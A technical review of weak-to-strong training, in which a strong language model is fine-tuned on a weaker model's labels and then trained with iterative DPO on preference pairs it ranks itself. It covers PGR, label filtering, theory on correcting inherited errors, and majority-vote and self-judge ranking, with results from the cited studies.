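# Training a strong model on its own preference pairs after weak supervision

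## The setting: a strong model taught first by a weaker one, then by its own comparisons

Weak-to-strong training takes a capable language model that has already learned from a large body of general text (pretraining) and trains it further (fine-tuning) on labels that a less capable model produced. Researchers use it to study how well people could supervise models whose work they can't reliably judge. Developers steer language models largely through human judgement. Raters compare answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes the kind of answer they prefer more probable. This works while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, but it is much less clear what happens when a model writes a million lines of code that no reviewer can follow. A small model supervising a large one creates a similar mismatch, which researchers can measure because they have the correct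 answers and can withhold them.

A later line of work adds a second stage. Once the strong model has learned from the weak labels, it writes several answers to each question, ranks them without access to the correct one, and trains on its own ranking, usually with direct preference optimization (DPO). Researchers hope this removes some of the weak model's mistakes, but it could also entrench them.

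### The 2023 experiment and its measures

The basic design comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI. They used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The tasks were 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a human rater had preferred. For each task, they split the training data in half. They fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on the first half with correct labels. The supervisor then labelled the second half, and they trained a large model, the strong student, on those labels, including the incorrect ones. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels.

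The supervisor's own score is the weak floor. The score of the copy with correct labels is the strong ceiling. The student usually lands somewhere between, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) expresses how far up it got:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak floor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak floor}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as if the labels had all been right. In a side experiment with image classifiers in the same paper, AlexNet, an old and fairly poor classifier, scored 56.6 per cent and supervised a much better vision model. The student reached 64.2 per cent against a ceiling of 74.9, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or about 0.42. A smaller student reached only 60.7 per cent but had a higher PGR, about 0.58, because its ceiling was only 63.7. PGR can also become very large when the supervisor's score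 and the ceiling are nearly equal. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports a PGR of 1,537.5 per cent on one preference dataset. PGR is therefore best read alongside the raw scores.

On the language tasks, students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even under very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. In chess, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40 per cent when student and supervisor were close in size. Students did worst at predicting human preferences, recovering roughly 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20. This is a concern for the second stage, where the student must judge which of two answers is better, though it may do so without a trained preference predictor.

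Burns and colleagues also found that students' rate of agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy, which can only happen if student and supervisor share some mistakes. An inherited error is a supervisor's mistake that the student has learned to repeat. The case for a second stage depends on whether self-ranking can remove these errors.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the analogy with human supervisors, both of which probably make the results look better than they should. Models are pretrained on enormous amounts of human writing, so they may imitate human errors more easily than those of a small model. The pretraining text also probably contained material close to the test tasks, which made the relevant knowledge easier to elicit with weak labels.

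### From fixed labels to written answers

For classification, Burns and colleagues had a remedy for copied errors, an auxiliary confidence loss:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's predicted probability of "yes" for input $x$, $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's, and CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from its target. In the last term, the target $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1 at a threshold $t$. The weight $\alpha$ rises from zero over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students. Most of their training target then comes from their own predictions, so training can reinforce a confident prediction that contradicts the supervisor's label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss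 raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 per cent to nearly 80. In later experiments by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, a log-confidence version of the loss was the only variant that showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

All of this needs a short, fixed list of labels. Burns and colleagues chose $t$ so that exactly half of each batch fell above it, which made sense because they had already balanced the classes. They describe the method as practical only with few classes. Worked solutions to maths problems don't come from a fixed list. Two correct solutions can differ in every line, and it is unclear what "rounding" a 200-word text to the nearest answer would mean. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) raise this objection in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* before proposing preference pairs instead.

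Imitation also works differently when the student learns to generate text rather than classify it. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) trains one student on several weak models at once. In its classification version, the student makes a single prediction per input. In its generation version, the student predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) of the weak model's text, given the weak model's earlier tokens, and the loss is averaged over every token. The student therefore picks up phrasing, layout and order of steps along with the final answer, and a wrong step becomes part of the context for everything after it. The results can be poor. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B on all the solutions Gemma 2B had written for MATH, a set of competition problems, the student scored 10.0 per cent, compared with its supervisor's 11.6.

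### The two losses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the imitation step. For a question $x$ and an example answer $y$ it minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_j$ is the $j$-th of them, $y_{<j}$ stands for all the tokens before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns. In the first stage $y$ is the weak supervisor's text. The loss gives the student something to copy and nothing to avoid.

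DPO needs a preference pair: a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same question. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from RLHF, which trains a separate reward model $r(x,y)$ and then looks for a policy (a language model, seen as a chooser of answers) with high reward, minus a penalty of $\beta$ times its divergence from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. That problem has an exact solution:

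$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The trouble is $Z(x)$, a normalising sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But solve for the reward and you get

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and the awkward term depends only on the question. Subtract the reward of one answer from that of another and it disappears. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, needs nothing more than this difference: it puts the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Substituting the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, for $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for a single pair (training minimises the average over all pairs):

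$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward of an answer, which is the reward formula above without the term that disappeared, and with the logarithm of the ratio written as a difference:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

At the start of training, the student and the reference are normally the same model, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.693. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. The implicit rewards become +0.069 and −0.069, and the loss drops to about 0.626. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller shift in probabilities gives the same loss, so the student stays closer to the reference. This helps when some of the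 pairs are wrong.

The implicit reward measures how much more probable an answer has become relative to the reference model, not how good the answer is. Right after SFT, a student that serves as its own reference gives every answer the same score, so the first round's ranking has to come from another source or from a different reference, such as the pretrained model. The DPO loss also treats every label as correct. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient weights each pair by $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, so pairs have the most influence when the implicit reward disagrees most with the label. This is efficient when the labels are right, but a wrong label has the most influence on pairs the student had ranked correctly by a wide margin.

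The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it can fall even when both become less probable. *MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024), a weak-to-strong method with several models, adds an SFT term on the chosen answer to guard against this. The loss becomes $L_{\text{DPO}} + \gamma L_{\text{SFT}}$, where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the SFT term.

Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model that produced the samples as the DPO reference. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) follows this recommendation. Its student first imitates text from weak models, and a frozen copy of that student then serves as the reference for DPO. When training runs over several rounds, the reference usually changes too. *G-Zero* (2026), a self-play method for open-ended text, and *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical analysis, reset it to the current model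 at the start of each round.

### The loop

Put together, the procedure runs like this:

1. Fine-tune the student on the weak supervisor's answers with the SFT loss, using all of them or a filtered part.
2. Sample several answers to each training question from the student, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Rank the answers without ground truth. The ranking signal might be the majority answer (the final answer that turns up most often among the samples), a grade that the student produces when prompted to act as a judge, a log-probability or an implicit reward.
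4. Make preference pairs, and drop the questions where the signal is too faint. Yang and colleagues, for instance, keep a question only if the majority answer reaches a set share of the samples.
5. Train the student on the pairs with DPO, against the frozen reference.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new student.

Steps 2 to 6 are called iterative DPO. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classes this as an on-policy method because the training answers come from the current model rather than a fixed collection. In the best-known example, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), Llama 2 70B wrote answers, graded them itself and trained on the result for three rounds. Both its answers and its grading improved, but it had no weak supervisor at the start.

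A general difficulty with the evidence is that published loops share most of their steps but differ in where the two answers come from and what ranks them. Some do not sample new answers. For example, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) re-implements the Bayesian method with two ready-made answers per question and ranks them by the weak models' log-probabilities.

| Method | Who writes the two answers | What decides the order |
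|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | The student, both | The student, prompted as a judge |
| *Why Self-Rewarding Works* | The student, both | The student's own log-probability |
| *G-Zero* | The student, both | Fixed in advance: the answer written with a hint wins |
| Yang and colleagues | The weak supervisor one, the student the other | The student's majority answer |
| Lyu and colleagues | Weak supervisors the chosen one, a student trained to misbehave the rejected one | Fixed in advance by the author's role |
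| Bayesian method, as re-implemented in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* | Neither: an existing dataset | The weak models' log-probabilities |

These differences affect the results. Yang and colleagues varied only which model wrote the answers in the preference pairs, with Llama 2 7B supervising Llama 2 70B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. After the first stage, the student scored 62.62 per cent. DPO on pairs that always included one answer from the weaker model raised this to 66.19 per cent. When the student wrote both answers, the score after DPO was 62.40 per cent. Success with mixed pairs is therefore poor evidence that a loop using only the student's text will work.

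The same caution applies to the ranker. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that preference labels from a weaker model can be more effective than human annotation, but it does not test the student's own ranking. Even with the same ranker, much of the gain can disappear on different data. Le and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict preferences from the labels of a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The student beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on held-out examples from the same harmlessness dataset, but by only 0.52 on another harmlessness dataset. Most direct tests of the full loop date from 2024 and early 2025 and use Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models, so their results apply primarily to those models.

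### Where new information could come from

The student trains on the weak supervisor's mistakes before it ranks any responses. If it also writes the responses it ranks, it gets no new information from outside, so it is reasonable to ask how this second stage could teach it anything.

Pretraining may be part of the answer. Burns and colleagues argue that weak labels don't need to teach the strong model a new skill, only to draw out what it already knows, and one of their experiments supports this. They used correct labels to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe was right 72 per cent of the time on the original pretrained model and 78 per cent on a model that had first been trained on weak labels, which was noticeably more accurate than that model's own outputs. Full fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82 per cent. The weakly trained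 student therefore contained better information than its answers showed, but the probe found that information using correct labels, which a student ranking its own samples doesn't have.

It may also be easier to check an answer than to write one. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) starts from this observation and suggests that training on self-made rewards can move probability towards good answers the model could already recognise. *Mind the Gap* (2024) defines the generation-verification gap, which is roughly how much the average quality of a model's answers rises if one reweights them by the model's own checks. Improvement requires samples that vary, checks that carry some information, and room to improve. A model that always gives the same answer leaves nothing to reweight, and a model with 99 per cent accuracy can gain at most one percentage point.

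Researchers disagree about how often the gap exists. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that it can be illusory, citing work in which the value of checking depends on the problem's difficulty and the models' abilities. It also cites evidence that models sometimes get worse when they correct themselves without outside feedback.

Weak supervision adds another difficulty, because the same SFT stage shaped both how the student writes answers and how it checks them. Suppose the supervisor habitually overlooks the word "twice" in word problems and the student has fully learned this error. The wrong answer is then the majority answer and probably also has the higher log-probability, so DPO makes it even more likely. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* makes this circularity explicit by defining the reward for an answer as its log-probability under the current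 model. Yang and colleagues similarly explain that their self-written pairs gave disappointing results because, without ground truth, "chosen" and "rejected" had come to mean the more frequent and the less frequent answer. Training on the student's own comparisons is more promising for questions where it has only partly learned the error, so that it answers wrongly in some samples but correctly in most.

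## First stage: fine-tuning the strong model on weak labels

The first stage has to produce a student that can grade its own answers. If the second stage uses the majority answer as its ranking signal, that answer needs to be right for most of the questions kept, and the samples must differ enough to form preference pairs. The student should also have learned as few of the weak model's errors as possible. Test accuracy measures only some of these properties, so the most accurate model after the first stage isn't necessarily the best one to continue with.

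This stage also helps get usable answers out of a pretrained model. When Yang and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B the GSM8K questions without any examples, it answered 12.36 per cent correctly, or 18.35 per cent when prompted to think step by step. With four worked solutions in the prompt (few-shot prompting), it reached 56.48 per cent, even though Gemma 2B had written the solutions and nobody had checked them. The student therefore had much of the required ability before any fine-tuning, and 56.48 per cent is a harder baseline to beat than the supervisor's score.

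### Training on every weak label

The simplest approach is to fine-tune the strong model on all of the weak model's solutions. On GSM8K, Gemma 2B scores 25.17 per cent, and Llama 2 70B scored 29.04 per cent after training on all 7,000 of Gemma 2B's solutions. That is about 27 points lower than Llama 2 70B scored with four of those solutions in its prompt. On MATH, the strong model scored slightly below its weak supervisor after training on all the solutions, but the difference was only eight questions out of 500, so it is safer to conclude that the training gained nothing than that it did harm.

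### Keeping the answers both models reach

Yang and colleagues therefore filter the weak labels by agreement. The supervisor writes a solution to each question, and the student, not yet fine-tuned, answers the same question from a few-shot prompt. The question stays in the training set only if the two final answers match. Each remaining question then has two solutions, so the student can be fine-tuned on the supervisor's solutions, its own, or both.

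On GSM8K, this process had two rounds. In the second, the models trained on the weak-written and student-written sets answered all the questions again, and the new matches became the training data for a fresh copy of the original student. The table gives test accuracy after the second round, with pass@10 (explained below) in brackets.

| Supervisor | Its own score | Student trained on all weak labels | Agreed, weak-written | Agreed, student-written | Agreed, both |
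|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 25.17 | 29.04 | 45.03 (71.49) | 60.12 (80.14) | 56.03 (85.14) |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.81 | 42.38 | 57.47 (77.26) | 63.76 (81.05) | 62.62 (86.28) |
| Mistral 7B | 59.51 | 61.33 | 66.72 (85.67) | 66.64 (84.08) | 68.39 (88.70) |

With Gemma 2B supervising, the best filtered model beat full imitation by 31 points, and PGR rose from about 8 per cent to about 75. Most of the improvement came from training the student on its own solutions instead of the supervisor's. In the first round, filtering raised the score from 29.04 to 42.91 per cent with the supervisor's solutions, but only from 58.61 to 59.21 per cent with the student's own. With the other two supervisors, filtering the student's own solutions added about 3 points.

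The whole first stage scored less than 4 points higher than few-shot prompting (60.12 per cent against 56.48). With carefully chosen examples, prompting alone reached 64.06 per cent, and adding a round of filtering and training raised that to only 64.75. However, choosing good examples without the correct answers is hard, and Yang and colleagues leave that problem open.

The student learns much better from its own solutions than from Gemma's, which is a little surprising because in the first round both sets covered the same questions and had the same final answers. GPT-4o checked a sample of the reasoning and found no errors in 73.1 per cent of Gemma's solutions and 73.8 per cent of the student's, so correctness can hardly explain the 16-point gap. Yang and colleagues suggest that models learn more easily from text that resembles what they would write themselves.

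### Why the mixed model goes on to the second stage

With Gemma 2B as supervisor, the model trained on both kinds of solution scored 56.03 per cent, 4 points below the model trained only on student-written solutions and slightly below the few-shot baseline. Yang and colleagues still chose it for preference training because it had a higher pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. With ten samples, its pass@k was 85.14 per cent, compared with 80.14 per cent for the model trained only on student-written solutions.

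The difference seems to come from how much each model's solutions vary. In the experiment with Llama 2 7B as supervisor, Yang and colleagues sampled ten solutions per question and counted how many were distinct, treating two as the same if their wording overlapped heavily. For more than 36 per cent of the questions, the student-written model produced nearly the same solution every time. The mixed model had learned two ways of writing a solution, and its samples varied more. This variety makes it easier to find both a chosen and a rejected answer.

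But a high pass@k only shows that at least one of the k samples is often correct. Suppose one of ten samples is correct and the other nine share a wrong answer. The question counts as a success under pass@10, yet a majority vote would mark the wrong answer as preferred. Yang and colleagues also don't report a second-stage run that starts from the student-written model, so there is no direct evidence that the mixed model was the better choice.

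### Errors that both models make

Agreement filtering removes a wrong weak label only if the student gives a different answer. If both models overlook the same word in a question and reach the same wrong number, the label stays. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let the supervisor be right with probability $a$ and the student with probability $b$, independently, and let $c$ be the probability that their answers coincide when both are wrong. The share of kept labels that are correct is then

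$$\frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)\,c}$$

With $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0.56$, roughly the Gemma 2B case, 89 per cent of the kept labels are correct if $c = 0.05$, but only 59 per cent if $c = 0.3$.

On GSM8K, Yang and colleagues found that 88 to 92 per cent of the labels kept in the first round were correct. On MATH, with Llama 2 7B supervising, 46 per cent of the answers on which the two models agreed were correct. Only 448 of Gemma 2B's 6,000 MATH solutions survived the filter. The student scored 13.2 per cent when trained on both versions of these, compared with 15.6 per cent when trained on Gemma's 644 correct solutions, selected using the true answers. Yang and colleagues then added to the agreed set some randomly chosen questions on which the models had disagreed, so the MATH student that entered the second stage had trained on partly unfiltered labels.

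Yang and colleagues justify the filter by arguing that two models with different representations of the data are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer. But the models aren't fully independent. The student's few-shot prompt contains the supervisor's solutions, which may be wrong. By the second round, both models being compared have trained on the same final answers, including any errors the filter missed in the first round, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it was in that round.

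*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes this limit precise for numerical predictions. It writes each supervisor's output as the truth plus an error, $g_j = f + e_j$. Adding any function $h$ to the truth and subtracting it from every error leaves the outputs unchanged. Disagreement between supervisors can therefore reveal how their errors differ, but not the part their errors share, however much unlabelled data is available.

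### Filtering by the supervisor's uncertainty

A filter can also rely on the supervisor alone. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) sampled ten solutions to each question from the weak model and used the majority answer as the label. They kept a question only if that answer's share of the samples reached a threshold. With Llama 3 8B Instruct supervising Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, filtering raised the student's accuracy from 75.20 to 80.28 per cent. PGR rose from 7 to 99 per cent, but the supervisor and the ceiling were less than 6 points apart. The gap was much wider with DeepSeek 7B Chat supervising DeepSeek 67B, which makes that result more informative. There, the student improved from 62.39 to 71.11 per cent. Both supervisors were chat models that their developers had already post-trained.

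A stricter threshold gives cleaner labels but can produce a worse student. On a MATH test of 5,000 problems, the DeepSeek student scored 19.96 per cent with a threshold of 30 per cent, 17.58 with 40 and 16.84 with 50. The weak model is consistent mainly on easy questions, so the filter discards the hard ones. As Shi and colleagues raised the threshold, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on MATH's five-level scale, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.79 to 4.31 per cent.

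To recover the discarded questions, Shi and colleagues have the fine-tuned student answer them, keep those it answers consistently, and retrain the original strong model on the enlarged set. This raised the DeepSeek student with the 50 per cent threshold from 16.84 to as much as 20.50 per cent. The new labels needed filtering too. On GSM8K, one Llama 3 student improved from 80.07 to 81.50 per cent with filtered relabelling but dropped to 78.84 when they added all of its answers. Relabelling also applies only to questions the supervisor answered inconsistently. If the supervisor gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, that answer passes the first filter and stays in the training set.

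*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) instead uses a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can already answer. It uses weak labels only for the other questions, after smoothing those labels across related examples. *DC-W2S* (2026) tries to select the most useful subset of noisy labels for training models that grade individual steps of biological reasoning.

### Filters trained on correct labels

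Another approach is to predict which weak labels are correct. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to do this from the weak model's internal activations. The network learns from a dataset with known answers and then scores weak labels on a different dataset, where the answers are unknown.

On five multiple-choice benchmarks, with OLMo 2 1B supervising OLMo 2 13B, the student averaged 74.7 per cent when trained on randomly selected weak labels. It averaged 76.7 with labels on which two weak models agreed, 80.9 with labels chosen by the learned filter, and 81.2 with the same number of correct labels. The differences were much smaller with Qwen3 0.6B supervising Qwen3 14B. Random selection gave 86.0, agreement 85.1, the learned filter 87.1 and correct labels 87.0. Agreement was worse than random selection for this student and for the 4B and 8B Qwen3 students.

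This is strong evidence that a weak model's activations hold information about its errors that its answers don't show. However, the filter needs correct labels from a similar task, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that it worked less well when the task format changed, for instance from multiple choice to chess. Li and Cai give a reason to think the filter might need only a modest number of correct labels. In their setting, the number needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many directions the supervisors' outputs leave unresolved. There are always fewer of these directions than supervisors, however large the student is.

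### What wrong solutions can teach

All these filters are based on the assumption that a wrong label is bad training data, which is less clear when the label is a long written solution. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math 7B on reasoning traces (step-by-step solutions) from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The student scored 60.2 per cent on MATH before this fine-tuning and 71.2 per cent after training on all the traces. It scored 79.0 per cent when trained only on traces that ended in the correct answer, and 70.2 per cent when trained only on those that ended in a wrong one.

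Wrong traces can evidently still teach a student to work at length and in order. The teacher's reasoning training mattered more than its size here: a 32-billion-parameter teacher without special reasoning training produced a student that scored 67.2 per cent, lower than the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's student. When Shi and colleagues removed the reasoning and trained on final answers alone, the student scored 13.64 per cent on GSM8K, below its supervisor's 14.6.

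Two features of the study by Yuan, Xiao and colleagues make these results less encouraging for weak supervision. The small teachers had already been through reinforcement learning, and the filter that gave 79.0 per cent used the true answers, which aren't available in a real weak-to-strong setting. The quality of the traces still mattered. With a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, training on all the traces lowered the student's score from 60.2 to 52.0 per cent, while training on only the correct ones raised it to 69.2. Wrong traces are useful when the student mainly needs to learn how to work through a problem, but they are a poor guide to which answer it should prefer.

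### When a student corrects its supervisor

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ask when a student trained on wrong labels can still get those examples right. Their answer concerns classification. Call two inputs neighbours if, say, one is a paraphrase of the other. Correction is possible when:

- the supervisor is right on more than half of the examples it labels in each class;
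- the mislabelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours;
- the student usually gives neighbours the same label;
- the student fits the weak labels well overall, but can't reproduce the mistakes without getting other examples wrong.

Within one class, and under some further technical conditions, they prove that

$$\text{err}(f, y) \le \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho + \text{err}(f, \tilde y) + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

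The left side is the student's true error, and $\text{err}(f, \tilde y)$ is how often the student disagrees with the weak labels. The supervisor's error rate is $\alpha$, and $\rho$ is the share of inputs on which the student treats some neighbours differently. The constant $c$ measures how well the correctly labelled examples connect to the mislabelled ones. The theorem considers certain sets of correctly labelled examples. Any such set that is large enough and contains a share $p$ of all correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among at least a share $cp$ of the mislabelled ones. Once $c$ exceeds 2/3, the last term is negative and the bound can fall below $\alpha$. If it does, the student has corrected some of the weak labels.

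Lang and colleagues tested the bound on film reviews with a crude supervisor, which labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible" and negative if it appeared less often. A student that only counts words could copy this rule exactly and correct none of its errors. They instead trained a linear classifier on sentence representations from a pretrained model. For negative reviews, $c$ was 0.85 and the error fell from 0.11 in the labels to 0.04 in the student. For positive reviews, $c$ was 0.50 and the error rose from 0.33 to 0.35. The bound predicted both outcomes, although one sentiment task is a narrow test.

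The same theory explains why a student can still do well on questions that filtering removes, if those questions have enough correctly labelled neighbours. The theory also fits what Shi and colleagues saw with strict thresholds, since a hard problem probably has few neighbours among the easy ones that remain.

Correction also depends on what the student can copy. For a linear student with fixed features and squared loss, Li and Cai split the supervisor's error $e$ into a part the student can represent, $Pe$, and a part it can't, $Qe$. The supervisor's risk is $\|Pe\|^2 + \|Qe\|^2$. The student keeps all of $Pe$ and drops $Qe$, so its risk is $\|Pe\|^2 + \|Qf\|^2$, where $Qf$ is the part of the truth it can't represent. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The theory doesn't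 cover full fine-tuning of a language model, but a 70-billion-parameter model can presumably represent almost any mistake that a 2-billion-parameter model makes, so its limited capacity is unlikely to filter out many of them.

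## Ranking the student's own answers without ground truth

Four of the five main ranking signals come from the student: the majority answer, the grades it gives as a judge, the implicit reward and plain log-probability. Training on the weak labels has just changed the student's weights, so the labels affect all four signals. The fifth is the score that weak models give the student's text.

### The majority answer

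Yang and colleagues sample the student several times on each question and treat the share of samples that give the most common final answer as the student's confidence. In their example, the threshold is 0.6 and eight of ten samples end in "4.2". Since 0.8 is above the threshold, they keep the question, which they would have dropped if only five samples had agreed. They treat 4.2 as the correct answer, so the eight samples that end in it are candidates for the chosen answer and the other two for the rejected one.

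The threshold measures agreement, which is only loosely related to correctness. If all ten samples are wrong, the pair ranks one wrong answer above another. Suppose the student gives one wrong answer half the time and the right answer 40 per cent of the time. In ten samples, the wrong answer has a 38 per cent chance of getting at least six votes, and the right answer has a 17 per cent chance. Often neither gets six votes and the question drops out, but when it stays, its label is wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

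The fullest test of majority ranking comes from Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*. For each question they draw $k = 8$ samples and give each sample $y$ a vote count $V(y)$, the number of samples that share its final answer. A sample with the most votes becomes the chosen answer $y^+$ and one with the fewest becomes the rejected answer $y^-$. If the samples all agree, there is nothing to reject, so they draw eight more at a higher temperature, which makes the sampling more random. They then multiply the loss for each pair by

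$$w(x) = \frac{V(y^+) - V(y^-)}{k}$$

A vote of six against one gives a weight of 0.625, and a tie gives zero. On GSM8K, this weighting raised the score after one round from 58.53 to 61.03 per cent. The loss also includes an SFT term on the chosen answer, which has the same weight.

Prasad and colleagues used no weak supervisor in this experiment. They started with the pretrained Llama 3 8B, which scored 41.17 per cent on GSM8K. Two rounds of training raised this to 63.91, almost the same as the 64.29 they got when they built the pairs from correct answers. On MATH, the score rose from 14.46 to 19.72 per cent, compared with 20.32 when they used correct answers. The rejected answers seem to have helped, because fine-tuning on majority answers alone reached only 56.71 per cent on GSM8K. Pairs ranked by ArmoRM, a separately trained reward model, gave 50.11 per cent, even though ArmoRM's developers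 had used the GSM8K and MATH training sets.

These gains seem to conflict with the result of Yang and colleagues, whose student gained nothing from pairs it had written entirely by itself. The different starting points probably explain much of this. Prasad and colleagues prompted a pretrained model without examples, so part of its improvement may have come from learning to set out a solution and give the answer in the expected form. A weakly supervised student has already learned this in the first stage. The training data also differed, since a Llama 3 model had written about 5,100 of the 6,500 questions in Prasad and colleagues' second GSM8K round.

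Results on a third task, the ZebraLogic logic puzzles, are some evidence that majority ranking does more than teach a format. Prasad and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, and one round of training raised its accuracy from 11.6 to 17.0 per cent. But they trained on the test puzzles themselves (without the solutions) and on variations of them, and most of the improvement was on easy puzzles.

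The threshold matters a great deal. Prasad and colleagues varied it on MATH and used the true answers to measure how much more often the chosen answer was correct than the rejected one.

| Minimum share of votes | Training pairs | Accuracy of chosen minus rejected answers (points) | MATH score after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 | 15.44 |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 | 16.34 |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 | 17.36 |
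| 70% | 700 | 68 | 14.76 |

With eight samples, the 10 per cent threshold excludes nothing, because a single vote is 12.5 per cent. Raising it to 50 per cent gave the best student. At 70 per cent the labels were cleaner still, but the student scored barely higher than before training, probably because so few pairs remained.

Majority ranking assumes that right answers coincide while wrong ones scatter, which is truer of some tasks than others. Prasad and colleagues measured the link between votes and correctness with Somers' D, a rank correlation on which 1 is a perfect match. It was 0.68 on MATH, 0.80 on GSM8K and 0.92 on ZebraLogic, where each answer is a whole grid, so two samples are unlikely to make identical mistakes by accident. On a yes-or-no question, all wrong answers are the same, so a vote is much less informative. The link also depends on the number of samples, and on GSM8K Somers'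 D rose from 0.39 with two samples to 0.89 with sixteen.

Weak supervision makes the assumption less reliable still, because the student repeats inherited errors across samples instead of making different ones each time. Hard questions are a problem even without inherited errors. On MATH, DPO on pairs that Yang and colleagues built from majority answers lowered the student's score by 1.4 to 2.6 points, depending on the supervisor. They attribute this partly to the student's poor judgement on hard problems. However, ORPO, a related loss that needs no reference model, raised the score by 1.0 to 2.2 points with pairs built the same way, so wrong labels can't be the whole explanation.

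Counting also requires final answers that a program can extract and compare. For long, free-form answers, a language model can compare them instead. *PoTRE* (2026), a study of reasoning methods without further training, counts exact matches for structured answers. For open-ended finance questions, it prompts a model to read all the candidates and pick the most common answer. A training loop could do the same, but its labels would then depend on a model's reading of the answers as well as on the vote.

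### The student as judge

For tasks such as writing advice or summarising a document, the student can grade its own answers. In pointwise judging, the prompt contains one answer and the student writes a score. In pairwise judging, the prompt contains two answers, and the student's probability for the token that names the first answer serves as its preference. Pointwise scores often tie, and tied answers can't form a preference pair.

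A pretrained model may not be able to judge answers well. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added 2,000 examples of judging to the fine-tuning data before the loop began, as *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues) had done. In a weak-to-strong setting, these examples would have to come from the weak supervisor, and the student might learn to judge as badly as the supervisor.

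Models of around 7 billion parameters rank answers poorly. Zhou and colleagues tested their judges on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. Excluding ties, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B was right about 50 per cent of the time, the same as chance. A model that started from the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B reached about 60 per cent.

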